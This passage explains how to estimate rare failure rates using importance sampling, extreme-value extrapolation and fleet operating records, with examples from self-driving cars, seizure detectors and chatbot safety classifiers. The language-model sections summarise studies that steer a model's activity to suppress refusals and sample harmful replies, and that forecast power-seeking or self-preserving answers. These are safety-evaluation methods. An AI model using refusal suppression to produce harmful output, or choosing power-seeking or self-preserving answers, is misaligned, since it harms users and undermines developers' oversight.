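The weights also depend on the operational profile, and checking how often dangerous cut-ins happen takes real data. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% requires about 10 million recorded trips, and measuring the crash rate directly would take only five times as many. The reduction is still valuable, because the recordings can come from ordinary cars and remain useful when the developers change the software.

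The best test mix would contain only situations in which the system fails, in the proportions in which they really occur. Every run would fail with a weight equal to p, so one run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this mix without knowing all the failures, but a program can approximate it in steps.

### Approaching failure in steps

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) estimates the probability of failure by starting with ordinary situations and shifting the mix step by step toward those with a smaller safety margin. At each step the program estimates how much rarer the new mix is than the last, and the product of these ratios gives the failure probability. A one-in-a-million failure takes six steps of one in ten, each of which can be measured with a few thousand runs. The program uses the slope of the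 safety margin to find which changes make a situation worse. A neural network reshapes the successive mixes to resemble each other, which makes the ratios more precise.

They compared the method with plain simulation on six tasks, using the same number of runs for both, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table gives the typical relative error over ten trials. The last column shows how many times as many runs plain simulation would need to match the new method, given that plain simulation's error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

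| Task | Failure probability | Error, plain simulation | Error, neural bridge sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 7% | 230× |
| Driving a small car up a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 31% | 2.6× |
| Landing a rocket, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 10% | 110× |
| Landing a rocket, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 9% | 11× |
| Car racing, first network | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 48% | 5× |
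| Car racing, second network | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 35% | 8× |

The saving depends heavily on the shape of the region where failures occur. In the hill task, this region is very irregular, and adaptive multilevel splitting, an older step-by-step method, had an error of 74%, worse than plain simulation. On the artificial function, plain simulation was also more efficient for failures more common than about one in a thousand.

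In the hill task, other researchers had proved that the controller would succeed from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. The proof did not cover a moving start, and when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed about 16 times in a million. In the racing task, the two networks had almost the same average scores, 903 and 899, but one had a disastrous race about 2.6 times as often as the other.

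Sinha and colleagues assume that the tester knows the operational profile, so every failure lies inside the modelled conditions by definition. They warn that a gap between the model and reality could lead to overconfidence.

### Virtual drivers who cause crashes

Researchers at the University of Michigan applied these ideas to automated cars in a 2023 *Nature* study. They surrounded a real car on a test track with virtual vehicles trained to make the dangerous moves that real drivers rarely make. They used dense reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from the dangerous moments alone. According to *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from Mcity, the university's test centre, this reduced the miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000. The headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. *TeraSim* (Sun,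 Yan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the group's next simulator, gives the method's speed-up as 1,000 to 100,000 times.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. A model of human driving gives the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make. The program multiplies this probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash and adds up the results for each vehicle. It then picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios P ÷ q over all its time steps.

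The new behaviour is supposed to be a weighted average of natural and dangerous driving. This keeps every natural manoeuvre possible, which matters because the estimate misses any failure that follows only from manoeuvres the test never makes. The printed formula leaves out the natural part and multiplies the rest by 3,000, which can't give a probability, so it is presumably a misprint.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, compared their simulated traffic with real crash records. Human drivers in the simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because they had tuned the simulator to crash statistics, adjusting how often simulated drivers overlook a neighbouring vehicle until the simulated crashes matched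 the real ones. Records not used in the tuning, such as crashes in another city, would provide a more independent check.

They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Using 936 hours of computing, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. Importance sampling isn't essential at such a high crash rate, since plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. At the human rate, plain simulation would need 33 million miles, so importance sampling's speed-up would matter much more.

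The test revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car tried to plan a new path around a vehicle slightly in its way and got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

However, this test doesn't measure the classifier's failures. The researchers skipped the perception software and gave the car the true positions of everything around it, so the crash rate leaves out crashes caused by misread images.

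The choice of dangerous manoeuvres also relies on a model of how likely a *human* driver would be to crash. An automated car may fail where a human wouldn't, and the test gives such situations no extra weight. This could matter a lot, because Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened on ordinary trips like those in the example above, without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

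Other work uses similar methods mainly to find failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports failures of a commercial self-driving truck system that plain simulation had not found. Finding a failure helps developers repair it, but estimating how often it happens also requires correct weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error guarantee for a limited number of samples. The guarantee covers sampling error but not errors caused by a wrong operational profile or an unrealistic simulator.

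### Harmful replies from language models

Importance sampling suits language models unusually well because they generate each word at random, with probabilities that a tester can read. The tester can therefore calculate P and q exactly for a given question, without a simulator.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives a harmful reply to a request it normally refuses. They shifted the model's internal activity in a direction that makes refusals less likely and collected replies from this unsafe version. They then weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The unsafe version has to stay close to the original, or a few replies with huge weights dominate the estimate. They therefore mixed the two models' word probabilities,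 or let the unsafe model write only the first few words, and searched for the settings with the smallest error.

Their first experiment shows why such a method is needed. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

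The weighted estimates agreed with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Five hundred replies were enough to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful replies 95% of the time.

Plain sampling can check these estimates only down to about 10⁻⁴, because the comparison used 10,000 replies per request and left out requests with no harmful reply. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the method's estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to confirm by sampling. If the unsafe version hardly ever produces some kind of harmful reply that the original can produce, the estimate will probably be too low.

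Rewording that request raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times higher. If one user in a thousand chose the second wording, the average risk would be 300,000 times the estimate for the first. Exact weights are therefore not enough to estimate the rate in real use, which also depends on how people phrase their questions. A second language model decided which replies were harmful, so its mistakes affect the estimate as wrong labels affect a test set.

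### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling works only if some failures are observed, but extreme-value theory can estimate the failure rate before any have been. It requires a continuous measure of how close the system came to failing. For cars, a common measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It is zero at a crash. For a pedestrian detector, the measure could be the gap between the score it gives a pedestrian and the minimum score for reporting one.

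The tester picks a threshold and studies only the cases that go beyond it. Under fairly general conditions, the amount y by which they exceed it follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far cases typically go past the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). Another version of the method takes the worst value in each block of time, such as an hour, and fits a related curve.

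Suppose a car has 200 encounters with a time to collision below 2 seconds in 100 hours of driving, and they fall short of 2 seconds by 0.2 seconds on average. A crash would fall short by the full 2 seconds. If ξ is 0, the chance of this is exp(−10) per encounter, or about 1 in 22,000. At two encounters an hour, the forecast is one crash in 11,000 hours, from 100 hours of data and no crashes. The other rows of the table use the same encounters and the same average shortfall:

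| Shape ξ | Forecast: one crash in about |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 13 billion hours |
| 0 | 11,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 880 hours |

With 200 encounters, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data are barely enough to distinguish between these rows. More hours would narrow the range, but the forecast would still depend on the curve keeping its shape between the closest near miss and a crash.

Road-safety researchers have used the method since at least 2006, when Songchitruksa and Tarko related near misses at city intersections to right-angle crashes. It is appealing because it needs no accident records. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to simulated traffic, calculates the crash risk in the observed hours, and scales it up to a full year. The paper cites earlier studies in which the method predicted crash numbers better than regression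 models did. Because the near misses come from a simulator, the forecast depends on how realistic the simulator is as well as on the curve.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the main assumption, that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. Late braking fits this well, because a slightly later reaction turns a near miss into a crash. A detector that fails to see a stopped car may not fit at all, because the car never brakes and there may be no near misses beforehand. If such a failure happened once in 1,000 hours and always caused a crash, the car in the example would crash about 12 times as often as forecast, and there would be a 90% chance of seeing no sign of the problem in the 100 hours.

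The source of the data can hide the same failures. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies by Anis and colleagues that estimated crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from recordings by automated vehicles' own sensors. The recordings give detailed paths for many road users, but a vehicle can't record a near miss with someone it failed to detect.

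Testers can check the curve over part of its range, for example by fitting it to encounters between 1 and 2 seconds and seeing whether it correctly predicts the number below 1 second. They can also repeat the fit with several thresholds, since a forecast that changes sharply each time is not trustworthy. Neither check covers failures with a different cause from the near-failures.

### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

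Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the same idea to predict harmful behaviour that appears only after a model has received many more requests than its developers tested. For 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. For each request, they calculated the probability that the tested model would reply with a particular harmful sentence. They used this probability to measure how close the model was to failing, which is informative even if the model never gives the harmful reply.

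They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). In the extreme tail, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall on a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one request in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in a hundred has a probability above 10⁻⁴ of getting a harmful reply, and one in a thousand has a probability above 10⁻². Going from 100 to 1,000 requests has halved the exponent from −4 to −2. If this trend continues, each further factor of ten halves it again, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 10⁻¹, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻⁰·⁵, or 32%. A developer who had seen no harmful reply in 1,000 requests could therefore forecast that a larger set would include some requests likely to get one.

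The forecasts were compared with actual results on larger sets of requests, and with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, ten highest scores | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
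| Share of requests above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from a test of 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% when 900 requests were used to forecast 90,000. By comparison, if none of 900 requests fails, we can conclude only that fewer than one request in 300 fails, at 95% confidence.

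The misses can still be very large. If the average error of 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method overestimated the highest probability more often than it underestimated it, which is the better way to be wrong in a safety test. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve.

Counting only a particular sentence as harmful is a narrow definition, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key piece of dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. Estimating these probabilities took at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests, so the method needed fewer requests but many more replies per request. Jones and colleagues suggested that importance sampling could reduce the number of replies, and Angell and colleagues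 later showed that it could.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on the questions a developer most needs to forecast, those where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

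Angell and colleagues repeated the forecasting with their own estimates and got a good match, but their test was easier. They randomly divided 7,725 requests into 30% for fitting and 70% for checking, so they extrapolated to a set little more than twice as large. The requests were 25 rewordings each of 309 questions, so most questions would have appeared in both parts.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. They also drew the test set and the larger set from the same source. A line fitted to past requests doesn't account for changes in how real users behave, such as when someone discovers a new way around a model's safeguards, which they can share with thousands of others.

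They suggest continuing the measurement after release by tracking the highest probability among incoming requests. Developers could then see whether it is rising faster than forecast and act before the first harmful reply.

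## Records from systems in operation

Only operating the system can confirm a forecast of rare failures. A system in operation receives inputs in their true proportions, so dividing its failures by its hours or miles of operation gives the rate that a safety target refers to, without a simulator or reweighting. But the record comes too late to help decide whether to release the system, and it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

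### Miles without a driver

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/λ rule, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. For an 80% chance of success, showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes 11 billion miles, and showing that they are 5% safer takes 215 billion. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

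One participant in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that nobody would build an autonomous car without abundant precautions, and that the realistic question is how much confidence driving adds to what people already have. Under the conservative Bayesian formula, an assessor with good grounds to be 90% sure beforehand that the cars are ten times safer than the limit needs about 76 million miles instead of 275 million.

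Driverless cars have now covered nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but in service with paying passengers. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five US areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

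| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three events give only a rough estimate of a rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 would be a reduction of about 85% from 58, if the human figure is right. Showing that a system fails much less often than a benchmark takes far fewer events than measuring its failure rate precisely.

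Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles for a conclusion about deaths, which Waymo does not report separately. At the 2013 rate, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a 2026 news article, found one death in the federal reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. Kalra and Paddock count deaths regardless of fault, so the run is no longer failure-free. If this was the only death, a fleet as dangerous as the 2013 average would have had one death or none about 20% of the time. A test planned to allow one death would need about 435 million miles.

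The benchmark must also be in the same unit as the fleet's crash rate. Waymo points out that American police reported 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should compare its rate with 3.3. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles is based on crashes, so using it would make a fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

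At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's distance amounts to about 10.9 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly thirty times the 10⁻⁸ that Goldman and Tsotsos give for road vehicles.

### Which crashes are common enough to compare

Waymo also breaks its crashes down by type. A dash means that it lists no figure.

| Crash type | Injury crashes: human drivers | Injury crashes: Waymo | Airbag crashes: human drivers | Airbag crashes: Waymo |
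|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | – | – |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | – | – |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | – | – |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Head-on | – | – | 13 | 9 |

The reductions are statistically significant for every pair except the last two in the airbag columns. The data are most clearly too sparse for head-on crashes, where a fleet that matched human drivers would average 13 crashes but have nine or fewer about one time in six.

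These figures depend on Waymo's choice of benchmark, which raises the human injury rate by nearly half to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The human figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

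Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*. They had to decide what counts as a crash, because federal rules at the time required companies to report any physical contact. They read the reports on 977 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 and excluded about a quarter, for example because the vehicle had only run over small debris or a person was driving it. For each of the other 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and at least two of the three had to agree on the answer. They decided that 22% of the 736 met this standard.

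By this definition, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 64 times in about 50 million miles, 68% less often per mile than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Counting every reported contact would have more than quadrupled the count, and the cars would probably have appeared to crash more often than people.

The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, but part of the gap probably comes from their different benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes on the streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. They could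 not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its mileage in enough detail.

### A vehicle's record is not its classifier's

A self-driving car's crash rate depends not only on its classifier but also on its sensors, its tracking and planning software, the staff who advise it remotely, and other drivers. An accurate classifier can do little about a driver behind the car who fails to brake. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

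The rate of misread images also cannot be calculated from the number of crashes. At ten frames a second, Waymo's 10.9 million hours would contain about 4 × 10¹¹ frames from each camera. Dividing the 183 injury crashes by that number gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame, but the classifier's error rate could be a million times higher if the tracker and the other sensors make up for most mistakes. The low figure would then depend on those safeguards, so a developer who moved the classifier to a simpler car could not rely on it.

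The software also changes as the miles accumulate. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them by release would leave too few events in each group, and notes that most of the miles are recent. The pooled rate is a reasonable measure of the service so far, but a new release could be worse than the average.

How long it takes to check a single release depends on which outcome is counted. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a release needs to drive 14 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that it is safer than people. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a release running on the whole fleet could cover that distance within weeks. The same test for deaths takes 275 million miles, which is over a year at five million miles a week.

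### False alarms per day

Some detectors monitor a continuous signal, which has no obvious trials. For example, doctors use electroencephalography (EEG) to record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and programs search these recordings for epileptic seizures. Research groups scored such programs in different ways until Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) proposed common rules in *SzCORE*.

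Under one set of rules for testing seizure detection programs, developers score each program twice. Sample-based scoring compares the program's labels with those of human experts second by second. Event-based scoring counts whole seizures, and a seizure counts as detected if any part of it overlaps an alarm. An alarm may come up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it. The rules merge events less than 90 seconds apart and split those longer than five minutes. The false alarm rate per day is the number of alarms that match no seizure, divided by the days of recording.

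Dan and colleagues leave out accuracy because seizures are so rare. A later competition under these rules used 4,360 hours of recordings with 398 seizures. If a seizure lasts a minute and a half on average, a program that never reports one would be right about 99.8% of the time.

The two ways of scoring can give very different impressions of the same detector. These are averages over patients from the tests that Dan and colleagues ran to try out their rules:

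| Detector and recordings | Seizures found | Seizure seconds found | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of alarm seconds that are correct | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, CHB-MIT | 37% | 11% | 65% | 72% | 1.7 |
| XGBoost, CHB-MIT | 67% | 48% | 75% | 52% | 2.1 |
| Transformer, Siena | 57% | 23% | 19% | 70% | 34 |

The random forest detects more than a third of seizures but marks only a ninth of the seizure time. That may be enough to call a nurse, but not to measure how long the seizures last. Most of the transformer's alarms are false, with 34 false alarms a day, even though 70% of the seconds it marks belong to real seizures. The false alarms must be much shorter than the correct ones, so they hardly affect the per-second score, but each could still bring a nurse to the bed.

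Event-based scoring is lenient in other ways. In an example from *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017), scoring by the second counts 83% of the seizure time as detected, with three false positives, while scoring by overlap counts every seizure as detected, with no false positives. Dan and colleagues call their own settings somewhat arbitrary and suggest that users adapt them to the purpose. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on EEG analysis, still uses those settings. It also notes that a single alarm can count as detecting several seizures.

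The competition itself took place in 2025. Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*, ran 28 detectors on recordings that the developers had never seen, from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. They ranked the detectors by a score that balances the share of seizures found with the share of alarms that were correct. Four of the results:

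| Detector | Seizures found | Share of alarms that are correct | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 37% | 29% | 1.3 |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| HySEIZa v2 | 72% | 8% | 29 |
| STORM | 99% | 1% | 290 |

A program that reported a seizure all day long would find every seizure. Because the rules split long events into five-minute pieces, it would also raise about 288 false alarms a day, almost exactly STORM's figure. If the table showed only the share of seizures found, the last row would look excellent.

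The number of false alarms per day matters because people have to respond to them. *Clinical translation of machine learning algorithms for seizure detection in scalp electroencephalography* (2024), a review, warns that frequent false alarms teach staff to ignore real ones, and says that developers should always report the rate. On a ward with 20 patients, 14 false alarms per patient per day would mean one about every five minutes. An earlier competition scored entries by subtracting 2.5 percentage points from the share of seizures found for each daily false alarm. Under that scoring, the 2025 winner beats DeepSOZ-HEM by about 34 points to 23, although it finds far fewer seizures.

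The hourly or daily false alarm rate is also easier to apply to other patients than the share of alarms that are correct. The Danish patients had about two seizures a day, and all had at least one during their stay. At the same false alarm rate, the winning program would raise about 40 false alarms a month for someone at home who has one seizure a month. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 29% in the hospital. The false alarm rate could also change at home, where people move around more, but it would not change merely because seizures are rarer.

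The detectors also had more misses in common than false alarms. For 91% of the false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the detectors agreed, so requiring two detectors to agree might remove many false alarms. But in 15 of the 65 patients, none of the five best detectors found any seizures, so a second detector would probably have missed the same patients' seizures. This is evidence from real recordings against assuming that two detection channels miss independently. It also means that the 398 seizures provide far fewer than 398 independent trials.

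### A billion requests a day

AI companies use classifiers to block or flag dangerous requests to their chatbots. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, and one in 100,000 is dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand.

| Result | Requests per day |
|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 9,900 |
| Dangerous, missed | 100 |
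| Harmless, flagged | 1,000,000 |

The classifier is 99.9% accurate, but it wrongly flags a million people a day, and only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Cutting false flags to one per 100,000 people screened would still leave 10,000 a day, about as many as the correct flags.

The operating record is good evidence about false flags, because reviewers can read a random sample of a few thousand flagged requests and closely estimate how many are harmless. Misses are much harder to find. The 100 missed requests are among about 999 million that the classifier let through, so reviewers would have to read about ten million of these to find one. The company could instead try 299 requests known to be dangerous and, if the classifier catches them all, conclude that it misses at most 1% of dangerous requests. But this is a test set again, and it may not resemble what users send. The company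 also can't build it from requests the service flagged, because the classifier caught all of those.

Driverless cars have the same problem, since they don't log near misses with people they fail to detect. Dan and colleagues could count missed seizures because three experts had labelled the whole recording, but few systems in daily use have anyone checking the data they don't flag.

### Fixing faults across a fleet

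Developers also use operating records to find and repair faults, so a fleet's failure rate can fall over time. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argued that these repairs limit the total number of accidents, however many hours the fleet runs. He noted that aircraft software is much more reliable than testing can demonstrate. If each of 100 critical systems per airliner failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, which is about the lowest rate that testing can demonstrate, there would be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40, from all causes.

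Suppose the software contains one dangerous fault. Each time it causes a failure, the engineers find and repair it with probability p_fix, which is the chance of diagnosing the fault multiplied by the chance of repairing it correctly. The expected number of failures before a successful repair is then 1/p_fix. If there are N such faults, and each failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, then

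expected accidents over the life of the fleet ≤ N × p_acc ÷ p_fix

In Bishop's aircraft example, the software has one fault (N = 1), one failure in ten leads to a repair, and one in a thousand causes an accident because pilots and backup systems deal with the rest. This limits the expected number of failures to ten and the expected number of accidents to 0.01. The formula does not include the failure rate, because a fault that causes frequent failures is repaired sooner and one that rarely does may never cause a failure in operation.

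This works only if the fleet stops while engineers fix the fault. If it keeps flying, the failure rate matters again. Bishop assumes a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a fleet that grows by ten units a month, each in use 60% of the time, and three months for each repair. Under these assumptions, the limit roughly doubles, to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. Over five years, he gets an average of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ without repairs.

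He seems to have made an arithmetic error. He puts the fleet's total at 1.6 × 10⁷ hours, but his formula for a growing fleet gives half that. The corrected average is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, and even immediate repairs would leave it slightly above the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. The gain from repairs is still about 40-fold.

The average also does not show that the first passengers take more of the risk. They fly with a rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target, and later passengers benefit from the repairs. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept arguments of this kind, and suggests using his to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

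Bishop's argument fits a classifier less well than ordinary software. He assumes that a repair introduces no new faults, but retraining a network on the images it got wrong can change its answers on any other image. He also assumes very few faults. If a classifier misclassified a thousand rare situations, each needing its own repair, the formula's limit would be ten accidents instead of 0.01. Failures are also harder to diagnose, since the engineers first have to learn that the classifier missed something. If they notice and repair only one failure in a hundred, the limit rises by another factor of ten.

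Developers can improve these odds by acting on failures that do no harm. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. According to the *Data* article, the federal reports included no incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the problem, whatever prompted the pause.
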